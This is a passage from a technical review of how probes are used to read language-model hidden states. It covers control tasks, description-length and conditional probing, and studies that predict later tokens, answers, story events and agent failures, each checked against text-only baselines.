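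Low selectivity does not prove that a probe's success comes from memorization. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which word each word depends on grammatically. A probe with a hidden layer had a selectivity of −0.7 but scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a simpler bilinear probe. Some of the grammatical information may be in a form that the simpler probe cannot extract.

Layers can also rank differently by accuracy than by selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of the word easier to read, which helps a probe on both the linguistic task and the control task.

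### The case for the best probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against keeping probes simple. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a state and a property. A probe's cross-entropy gives a bound on this quantity, and a lower expected loss makes the bound tighter. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, and there is no distinction between a state that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task.

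They also object to control tasks directly. The best solution to the part-of-speech control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, which returns the tag a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

The argument for using the best probe is correct if the goal is to estimate mutual information, but Pimentel and colleagues also show that probing with this goal tells us nothing about the model. They studied BERT, a model that produces a vector for each word in its context. If BERT always produces different vectors for different sentences, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore tell us only about language. For the same reason, a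 perfect probe of a language model's complete state would measure only how well the text so far determines the model's output.

Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, since they also identify the word. Yet the estimated gain over fastText was positive in only five languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The probes had failed to extract some of the information in BERT's vectors, so even these estimates measured only usable information.

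Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should define ease of extraction more rigorously. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply that usable information is already such a definition, and that the purpose of probing is not to estimate mutual information. The two positions are compatible in practice. Researchers should use the best available probe if they want a lower bound on mutual information, but if they want to know how accessible the information is, they should fix a family of probes in advance and then find its best member.

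*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends using the least expressive probe unless there is a reason for a more complex one. It also recommends control tasks and checks across random seeds and data splits, and warns against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own baseline, called a control function, which removes information from the representation, for example by replacing a word's vector in context with a fixed vector for that word. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that control functions and control tasks have the same error, apart from terms that do not matter for choosing a probe. The two criteria agreed closely in their experiments.

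### A probe that memorizes only with a trained model

Selectivity is hard to interpret for another reason, which is that the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, built a probe without a separate classifier. They left the weights of the language model GPT-2 unchanged and trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, which prompted the model to output the part of speech of a given word. They compared this with ordinary probes on the trained model and on a copy with random weights:

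| Probe | Trained model, real task | Trained model, control task | Random weights, real task | Random weights, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The prompting probe had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.80 points. But on a model with random weights, it barely beat always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control task. It could learn the control task's random tags only on a trained model.

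Training the language model makes words easier to recognize and to associate with new labels, which helps the probe on the control task too. The 74.48% on that task therefore doesn't measure the probe's own capacity, and the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much information the model encodes. A high control score is still a warning that memorization could explain a result.

### Description length

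Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the hidden states, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible, and both use the same probe to predict them. A label takes fewer bits the better the probe predicts it.

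In the *online code*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. With $K$ possible labels, each label in the first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits. Both sides then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, and they retrain after every block. If the blocks end at $t_1,t_2,\dots,t_S$, the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

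where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

For example, take 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits, at one bit per label. With one set of hidden states, the probe's loss falls to 0.3 bits per label after training on the first block and 0.2 after training on the first two, so the total is $100+120+100=320$ bits. With another set, the losses are 0.9 and 0.2, so the total is $100+360+100=560$ bits. Both probes end with the same loss, but the first has a shorter code because it learned more from the first 100 labels.

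In the *variational code*, the sender transmits the probe's weights as well as the labels, so the message length directly reflects the size of the probe. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits. The number of bits needed for the weights is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference between distributions, from a distribution agreed in advance to the one fitted in training.

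Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second:

| Layer | Accuracy | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

For the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random tags with eight of the designs, but the real tags had the shorter code with all ten. The variational code gave similar results and removed unneeded units from the probe. For the model's first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random tags.

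The two codes may not always agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which also uses description-length probing, cites earlier work by Blier and Ollivier in which the variational code often gave loose results and the online code gave much tighter ones.

Using description length makes the probe's design less important, but the design still matters because researchers have to choose a type of probe and a training procedure. The total description length also grows with the number of labels, so it is comparable only between representations of the same data set. If the data set has repeated runs from each prompt, all runs of a prompt should be in the same block. Otherwise a probe can shorten the code by memorizing how earlier runs of that prompt ended.

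### Conditional probing

Researchers often measure what a hidden state adds to a baseline $B$, such as features of the visible text, by training a probe on each and subtracting the scores. This can miss a real contribution. Suppose a later answer consists of two independent fair bits, and a probe can read only the first from the baseline and only the second from the hidden state. Each probe extracts 1 bit, so the difference is 0, just as it would be if both probes extracted the same bit.

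Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the baseline to both probes:

$$\text{score}([B;S])-\text{score}([B;\mathbf 0]).$$

Here $[B;S]$ is the baseline joined to the hidden state, and $\mathbf 0$ is a vector of zeros that takes the state's place. If the score is the negative of the average loss, the result estimates conditional usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(S\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,S).$$

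In the example, the joint probe extracts 2 bits and the baseline probe extracts 1, so the state adds 1 bit to the baseline. If the state had encoded only the same bit as the baseline, it would have added 0.

Hewitt and colleagues used ELMo's word vectors as the baseline for predicting parts of speech. Ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, which has twelve transformer layers above its word vectors, part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors also remained accessible in much deeper layers than ordinary subtraction suggested. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend across layers.

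Conditional probing suits questions about future behavior because researchers can choose the baseline to match the claim. If the baseline is the visible text, a positive score means the model has made information accessible that the probe family could not extract from the text features alone. If the baseline is the next token, the score measures what the state adds about later tokens, which would be zero in the two-state chain.

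Padding with zeros does not make the comparison completely fair, because weights on zeros have no effect and the joint probe therefore has more ways to fit its training data. The resulting overfitting can make the difference on held-out data too small or even negative. Researchers can check for this by replacing the state with one from a randomly chosen run, which gives the probe just as many active inputs but no relevant information.

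### Controls for future behavior

The prompt may already make a model's future behavior predictable, and control tasks do not address this problem. In Bulut's experiment, a probe distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.849 overall but 0.496 within a problem. Suppose a researcher added a control task by giving each problem a random label and testing the probe on new problems. The new labels would be unpredictable, so the probe would score about 0.5. Its selectivity would then be about 0.35, which would look high even though the probe had detected nothing about the individual run.

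Each control excludes a different explanation for a high score:

| Control | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each recurring item, such as a word or prompt | The probe memorized a label for each item | The prompt makes the outcome predictable |
| Splitting by prompt | The probe recalled the outcomes of prompts from its training data | The probe recognized an easy or difficult kind of prompt |
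| Text-only baseline | The visible text is just as predictive for a reader of the baseline's strength | A stronger reader of the text would do as well |
| Untrained model | The architecture makes the target readable without training | Training made features of the prompt easier to read |
| Labels shuffled within a position | The probe inferred the position and predicted its usual outcome | The probe distinguished easy prompts from difficult ones |
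| Labels shuffled within a prompt | The probe predicted each prompt's usual outcome | The text written so far in the run reveals the outcome |

Splitting the data by prompt matters most when there are many runs per prompt. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half, and nothing about a prompt indicates which half it belongs to. A probe trained on some runs of every prompt can memorize each prompt's usual outcome and reach 90% accuracy on the remaining runs. On new prompts, it would be right 50% of the time. A control task that assigns each prompt a random label would detect this memorization if runs of the same prompt appeared in both the training and test data.

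The result of the untrained-model control depends on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them, and a linear probe still identified 96.3% of parts of speech. Voita and Titov did the same with another version of ELMo. Accuracy on the first layer was slightly lower with random weights than with trained ones (95.7% versus 97.8%), but code length differed more (294 versus 192 kilobits). Li and colleagues randomized all of GPT-2's weights, and accuracy fell much further.

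An untrained model used as a control should read the text that the trained model wrote, and the probe should use the untrained model's hidden states to predict the trained model's later output. If the untrained model wrote its own text, both the hidden states and the prediction target would change. An untrained model's states also identify the text, so the comparison shows only what a limited probe can extract.

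### Position controls in a chain-of-thought study

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) shows how to design a control for a specific alternative explanation. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave two models 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They had each model write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) and saved the hidden state at every token. They then inserted each state into a separate run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled a state "recovering" if the model now gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise.

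The probes predicted this label from the state alone. On average across tasks, 17% of the states were recovering in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. States from the same chain resemble each other, so Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the questions into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four.

A probe could still exploit position, because states from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. Two controls tested for this:

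- The *origin control* gives all states at the same position one random label, while preserving the overall success rate. A probe can learn these labels only by working out each state's position.
- The *within-position control* keeps the real labels but exchanges them at random between states that share a position. Every position keeps its success rate, but the labels no longer belong to the right states. A probe can do better than chance only by predicting the success rate of each position.

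| Model and layer | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The scores are AUROCs averaged over the 25 tasks. An origin score of 0.615 means the states encode some information about their position. But a probe using only the success rate at each position would score about 0.552, so position explains little of the probe's 0.836. The difference of 0.284 is the selectivity against the within-position control. Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. The weakest result was for Qwen on causal judgment questions, where the probe scored 0.524 and its selectivity was 0.042.

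These controls do not show whether a probe detects something about an individual state or only that the question's answer is easy to recover. Shuffling labels within a position moves them between questions, so it also removes any information about which questions are easy. Splitting by question prevents a probe from recalling a particular question, but the probe could still recognize an easy kind. The probes also transferred to other tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.663 on LLaMA compared with 0.518 for the within-position control. This makes a cue specific to one task less likely, although general signs of difficulty could transfer as well. Shuffling labels among the states of each question would directly test whether the probe distinguishes those states. A baseline that uses only the text so far would show whether that text is enough to predict if a state will recover the answer.

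### Units and the entropy of the target

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) argue from two examples in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that probe scores can reflect the choice of target instead of the information in the state. They prefer to compress hidden states into codes and estimate mutual information by counting.

One concerns numerical targets, such as the length of a reply. Suppose a linear probe predicts the mean of a normal distribution whose variance is fixed at ½. Usable information then equals the variance of the target times $R^2$, the share of the variance that the probe explains:

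$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=R^2\,\text{Var}(Y)\ \text{nats}.$$

Let $X$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ be independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and let $Y=X+\varepsilon$. The variance of $Y$ is 2 and $R^2$ is ½, so the usable information is 1 nat. Multiplying $Y$ by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 and raises the usable information to 100 nats, while the mutual information stays at 0.35 nats. Similarly, measuring a reply's length in hundreds of tokens instead of single tokens would divide the usable information by 10,000.

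The calculation is correct, but the problem comes from the fixed variance and is easy to avoid. Researchers can first standardize the target to a variance of 1, which makes the score 0.5 in any unit. They can also let the predictor fit its own variance. Usable information then becomes $-\tfrac12\ln(1-R^2)$, which is 0.35 nats in any unit and equals the mutual information in this example. The problem does not arise with discrete labels, such as answers or event types, because their probabilities have no unit.

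A linear probe may predict the logarithm of a reply's length better than the length itself, even though each determines the other. Usable information should then differ between the two targets, because it measures how easily a given family of probes can predict a target. Researchers therefore have to state which version of the target they used.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also report that squared-error usable information failed their easiest validation test and was not useful for measuring how far ahead a model plans. This is a reason to avoid the squared-error version when predicting whole activation vectors, but it isn't evidence against measuring usable information about a small set of labels.

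Their other example compares two targets for a probe that reads $X$, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. The first target, $Y_1$, is always 0, and the second, $Y_2$, equals $X$ half the time and 0 otherwise. The probe predicts $Y_1$ perfectly and makes many errors on $Y_2$. Yet $X$ carries no information about $Y_1$ and, by their calculation, 1.66 bits about $Y_2$.

The figure of 1.66 bits is correct if $X$ is a whole number from 1 to 10, with each equally likely. $X$ then has an entropy of 3.32 bits, and $Y_2$ reveals $X$ half the time. But $X$ is continuous in the paper's example, so the mutual information is infinite, because half the time $Y_2$ reveals every decimal place of $X$. The 3.32 bits the paper uses for this case is a differential entropy, which depends on the unit of measurement and does not limit the mutual information.

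The discrete example is a valid objection to comparing raw accuracy or loss between targets. It does not apply to usable information, which is the target's entropy minus the loss. For $Y_1$, the entropy and loss are both 0 bits, so the usable information is 0. $Y_2$ has an entropy of 2.66 bits. A good probe with access to $X$ cannot predict whether $Y_2$ will be $X$ or 0, so its loss is 1 bit and the usable information is 1.66 bits.

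Researchers need the same subtraction when they compare horizons. In a path-finding task that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used, every correct path ends at node 2, so a probe can predict the last step of a correct path with 100% accuracy from any hidden state. But the hidden state provides 0 bits of usable information about that step.

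## Observational studies: decoding later output from hidden states

In an observational study, researchers record a model's hidden states, let the model continue generating, and train a probe to predict the later text from those states. Such probes have predicted upcoming tokens, answers, reply lengths and types of story event. Few of these studies compare the probe with a strong text-only baseline, and those that do mostly find that the probe's advantage is small or limited to the near future.

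### The next few tokens

In 2023, Pal and colleagues asked how much information a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B contains about the three tokens after the next one. They tested their methods at 1,000 positions in passages from the Pile, the text collection used to train the model. The methods had to predict the model's own greedy output.

Two of the methods were linear probes. One predicted the later token directly, and the other predicted the last-layer hidden state at the later position, which the model's own output layer then converted into a token.

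The other two methods transplanted the hidden state into a different text. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Pal and colleagues took the hidden state at "in" and used it to replace the last hidden state of an unrelated handwritten prompt, such as a request to say something about a topic. If the model then writes "New York City", that one vector contained enough information to produce the phrase. The other transplant method replaced the handwritten prompt with ten artificial tokens trained to bring out the information.

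The trained prompt worked best, identifying the token after the next one with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of adjacent token pairs. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read from the last layer. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. The study used only positions where the model had predicted the next token of the passage correctly, and these are probably easier than average.

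The 48% overstates what the hidden state contributes, because the transplanted run also received the tokens in between. To predict "York", it had both the transplanted state and the word "New", and a language model can often predict "York" from "New" alone. Pal and colleagues did not report a run with the same trained prompt and tokens but no transplanted state, which would have measured this effect. The linear probes received only the hidden state and were much less accurate. When the state came from a lowercase word preceded by a space, the most common case, they scored 26% and 21% at layer 14, compared with 52% for the trained prompt.

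These results support the claim that output two to four tokens ahead can be predicted from one hidden state. They provide little evidence about whether the state predicts better than the text does, because the text-based baseline, a table of token pairs, is very weak. The transplant shows that the model's later layers can use the vector in a different context, but the model may not rely on that vector to write "York" in the original run. It computes new hidden states after "New" and can work out the rest of the name from the text.

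### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, extended the horizon from a few tokens to the entire response. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base versions of the same models. Their probes, which had one hidden layer, predicted six properties of the response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
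- which of four animals would appear in the continuation of a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for instruction-tuned models and less strongly for base models. The probes for the other four properties beat random guessing on both kinds of model. They also beat it, though less clearly, on data sets they had not been trained on. Within each model family, the probes scored higher on larger models. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were far less accurate than the probe, and the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths.

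Dong and colleagues define response planning as occurring when a probe predicts a property of the upcoming response non-trivially, so the models plan by their definition. But the study has no text-only baseline. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem calls for a longer reply than a question about the capital of France, and a reader can tell this from the questions alone. The study also used greedy decoding, so the scores cannot reflect differences between runs of the same prompt.

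To enlarge the data set, Dong and colleagues also took some hidden states from partway through responses, several tokens before the decisive words. In one example, the model explains that a person who wants company would go to a populated area, and then chooses option B, "populated areas". A state from just before the letter B follows text that already reveals the answer.

The same problem affects their measurements over the course of a response. The probes for the animal and for the correctness of the answer scored high at the start, lower in the middle and higher again near the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as an initial overall plan, followed by word-by-word writing and then renewed clarity. But we would also expect the final rise if the text simply accumulated clues. The study therefore supports the claim that these attributes are predictable across prompts, but neither of the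 two stronger claims. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information influences what the model writes.

### An animal that a probe can read but a patch rarely changes

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, dispute that successful probing is evidence of planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict far ahead even though it has nothing to plan. They reserve the term *latent planning* for an internal representation that both causes the model to write a particular word or concept later and shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it.

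A replication of the animal experiment used 1,000 opening sentences from children's stories. Each model had to add one sentence that introduced a new animal, and a probe tried to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first. It was close to 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

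Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the model uses this information. They paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and replaced the activations at the last token of the first prompt with those from the second, in all layers at once. If those activations determined the animal, the model would write the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested. In most cases the animal did not change.

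The wording of the continuations showed no sign of planning either. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written "a small, curious" without already encoding "fox".

The patching result is strong evidence that the activations at the last prompt token do not fix the animal, but weaker evidence against planning in general. The patch left the keys and values of all earlier tokens in place, so the model could still attend to the original opening sentence and to any representation of the animal stored at those positions. Hanna and Ameisen also note that if several features determine the animal, an intervention would have to change all of them. The simplest explanation is that the opening sentence makes some animals more likely than others, which lets a probe predict the animal early even though the model selects one only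 when it reaches that point in the sentence. Interventions on future words have had larger effects in other settings, including rhyming verse.

### Answers during a chain of thought

If a model works out its answer before it writes its reasoning, a probe should be able to decode the answer early. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 tasks with a probe called Tele-Lens, which passes one hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

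In the parity task, the model sees a string of digits and must say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times. It solves this by going through the digits one at a time. The table gives the probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Moment in the reasoning | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits left to count | 0.51 | 0.52 |
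| One digit left to count | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| All digits counted | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The prompt determines the correct answer, so in principle the information was available from the start, but the probe could not extract it until the model had finished the count. This is what one would expect from a state that contains only a running count. Even when only one digit remains, the parity of the count so far does not help predict the final parity if that digit is as likely to match as not. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points in a list of connections lay on the same loop. The probe's accuracy stayed flat until the reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

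On easier tasks, such as questions about common sense or general knowledge, the probe's accuracy jumped within the first few tokens of reasoning. But on almost every task, the best early probe was less accurate than the same model answering immediately without any reasoning. The comparison favors the model, because it can use its complete state while the probe reads only one vector. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the probe had found a finished solution.

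A coarse signal can still be useful. Xu and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning and asked for an immediate answer whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. With a strict confidence threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and on none of the parity problems. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

Results for other targets also suggest a short horizon. For the trained 7B model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and this share fell steadily up to the eighth. It stayed high for longer only in tasks with formulaic reasoning, such as parity.

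Total reasoning length may be only an apparent exception. The probe predicted it well for parity and one other task, but a baseline that only counted the items in the prompt might do as well on both. In these tasks the model works through its input item by item, so a longer input leads to longer reasoning. In the loop task, where the length depends on the path between the two points, the probe's predictions were unreliable. An item-counting baseline could also match some of the length predictions of Dong and colleagues.

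Xu and colleagues did not compare the probe with a text-only predictor, so their study tests only whether later output can be predicted from hidden states. The results support this at short range for all tasks and at long range for some easy ones. The parity result does not prove that the answer is absent from the state before the count ends, since the answer could be spread over several positions or take a form that the probe cannot decode. A probe's accuracy also does not show when the model commits to an answer. Determining that requires measuring the model's own output probabilities.

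### Types of event in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, measured the horizon in events instead of tokens and compared the probe with several text-only baselines. They gave four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the same instruction, "Write a long story", and sampled 500 stories from each. Because the prompt never changed, the information must come from what each run had already written rather than from differences between prompts.

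Another language model marked the main events in each story, 23,355 in all, and labeled each by the kind of change it involved. An event could be internal (a change in a character's thoughts, feelings or motives), social (a change in relationships) or a change in the outside world, and 36% had more than one label. Three human readers checked 30 of the stories. A majority accepted 92% of the marked events, and their agreement with the labels was moderate to high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.63 and 0.85.

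Linear probes used the single hidden state at the end of each event to predict the labels of the next event and of each one after it. The split between training and test data kept all samples from a story together. The metric was average precision, which is high when a predictor ranks events with a label above events without it. A predictor that gives every event the same score has an average precision equal to the label's base rate.

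For the text-only baselines, Jung and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a passage into a vector, and trained the same kind of linear probe on the result. One main baseline embedded the whole story so far. The other embedded it in chunks that ended where events ended, and averaged the vectors. The study also included weaker or more specialized baselines, such as the last three sentences or only the position in the story. The table gives the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels:

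| Model | Base rate | Position only | Whole story so far | Averaged chunks | Last three sentences | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.541 | 0.572 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.473 | 0.590 | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.653 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.590 | 0.656 |

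The hidden-state probe beat the base rate by 0.190 to 0.282. It beat the better of the two main text baselines by 0.041 to 0.090, so most of the apparent lookahead could also be obtained from the text. Position alone accounted for more than a third of the gain over the base rate in Gemma and Qwen. For three of the four models, a baseline using the last three sentences did better than either main baseline, and for Qwen it reduced the probe's lead to 0.034.

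The probes continued to beat the base rate further ahead. The gains were statistically significant for at least the next four events in every model, and for the next nine in Gemma. The advantage over the text vanished much sooner. The next table gives the hidden state's score minus that of the better main text baseline:

| Model | Next event | 2 events ahead | 3 events ahead | 4 events ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
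| OLMo | 0.090 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Qwen | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.008 | −0.017 |
| Gemma | 0.081 | 0.012 | −0.014 | −0.022 |
| Mistral | 0.081 | 0.008 | −0.014 | −0.019 |

Only the leads for the next event were significant against both main baselines. OLMo's lead for the event after that had a 95% interval of −0.002 to 0.053, so it might be real, but the study was too small to tell.

The results fit a simple account of storytelling in which a quarrel between two friends makes further social events likely for some time, and anyone who has read about the quarrel can predict them. The hidden state adds information mainly about the next event, which is still some distance away, since marked events were 344 characters apart on average. But Jung and colleagues did not test whether the state adds any information beyond the next few words, which may already lead into the event. The study supports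 the claim that events are predictable several events ahead, and that for the next event, the hidden state allows better predictions than these particular readers of the text made.

Jung and colleagues also tried to steer the stories. At every step of generation, they shifted the hidden state along the direction that increased the output of the probe for social events. They measured the size of the shift in standard deviations of the normal hidden states along that direction. In OLMo, adding 16 standard deviations raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points and their average number per story from 3.6 to 4.6. Subtracting the same amount lowered the share by 24 points and the average to 1.4. The effects were larger at 32 standard deviations, but 7 of the 100 stories generated with the positive shift contained no identifiable events.

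A push of the same size in a random direction also changed the stories, lowering the share of social events by 7 points at 16 standard deviations. The probe's direction had clear effects beyond this, but they weren't limited to social events. The forward push also reduced internal events by 7 points and changes in the outside world by 10.

The method failed in Gemma, although Gemma had the highest probe scores of the four models. Pushes of 8 standard deviations in either direction lowered the share of social events. Most of the stories degenerated at 8 standard deviations, and all of them did at 16.

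Even the success in OLMo is weak evidence that the model normally uses the information the probe decodes. Neither push had a significant effect at 4 standard deviations or less after correction for multiple tests, so the reliable effects came from states far outside the normal range. The push was also applied at every token, so a direction that makes the model write about relationships in the current text would produce more social events without representing any future event. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the story, but not that the state at the end of one event determines the type of the next.

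### Predicting errors against cheap baselines

Probes that predict a model's mistakes are useful in practice, but other signals that are easier to obtain can also predict them. The model's output probabilities reflect its uncertainty, the prompt often indicates how hard the question is, and the task's past failure rate may be on record.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, studied an error that is hard to spot by reading the prompt. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differed only in an irrelevant detail, and used algebra software to prove that the detail could not affect the answer. In one set, the problem was to find an object's kinetic energy, and the irrelevant detail was the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer of 36 joules each time, but as the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square meters, the log-probability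 of that answer fell by 1.03 nats, a drop in probability of almost two thirds.

The target was whether this log-probability would drop by at least 0.5 nats within a set. That was the case for half of the 140 sets with labels. The probe read hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model generated any of its answer, and the test sets were always ones it had not trained on. The table gives AUROCs on 135 sets:

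| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, probe trained to predict correctness | 0.766 |
| Hidden states, probe trained on the target | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the next token, with a fitted classifier | 0.727 |
| Nine prompt and output measurements combined | 0.705 |
| Comparison of the outputs for two versions | 0.668 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Written chain of thought | 0.599 |
| Another language model's judgment | 0.480 |

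The probe also scored 0.11 higher than a simple predictor that used the words of the prompt, and 0.16 higher than one that used the model's written reasoning. This is evidence that the hidden state makes accessible some information that these predictors don't extract from the text.

Most of the probe's advantage disappears when it is compared with entropy, which requires only the output probabilities. The difference was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. When Mishra and colleagues added the hidden states to the nine combined measurements, the AUROC rose by 0.067, but the interval for that increase also just included zero. The result would have looked much more impressive if they had compared the probe only with the prompt words, as many probing studies would. The sample is too small to establish that the probe and entropy are equally good, and the probe's score is probably slightly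 too high because it comes from the best of 28 layers.

It is also uncertain what the probe detects. A probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly did just as well on this target, which suggests that difficulty plays a part. After Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the score that correctness explained, 0.738 remained, so difficulty is not the whole explanation. On 15 new sets, a probe with fixed weights scored 0.820 overall but only 0.667 and 0.688 within the two types of irrelevant detail, so much of the overall score came from telling the types apart.

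A probe's advantage over output probabilities can also depend on how researchers summarize those probabilities. Xu and colleagues used Tele-Lens to predict whether the trained 7B model's answers were correct. They averaged the probe's uncertainty over the five most confident positions in the reasoning and reached an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best measure based on output probabilities. But the measures based on output probabilities were averaged over all tokens, most of which are routine. For Qwen3-32B, averaging over only the 100 least expected tokens instead of more than 7,000 raised one of these measures from 0.72 to 0.78, but the comparison with the probe did not include this improved baseline. The probe's chosen positions also tended to be near the end of the reasoning, where there is little left to predict.

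For AI agents that carry out long tasks, the most revealing baseline uses no information from the current run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at the same task. Over 80,036 runs of a coding agent, this score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.945, higher than that of most published monitors that read the agent's actions.

On a collection of runs by 17 models, the record of other attempts alone scored 0.894, and features of the current run alone scored 0.726. Combining them scored 0.923, so observing the entire run added only 0.029 to the score from the record alone.

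Within a task, early predictions are close to chance. The visible record became more informative later in some data but not in all. For the 80,036 runs, the score rose to 0.653 after 20 turns. In another collection of 67,074 runs by a stronger model, it stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth. These predictors were text-based, and a probe on later hidden states might do better.

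Run length can also give a monitor a false advantage. Some monitors predict after a fixed fraction of the run, such as the first 20%. Locating that point requires knowing the run's total length, which is itself related to failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore cut the runs after a fixed number of turns. They also cite earlier findings that failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones by the same agent, but that this relationship often reverses between different agents on the same task. A length baseline that works well within one agent's runs can therefore be misleading across agents.

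### When the text predicts better than the state

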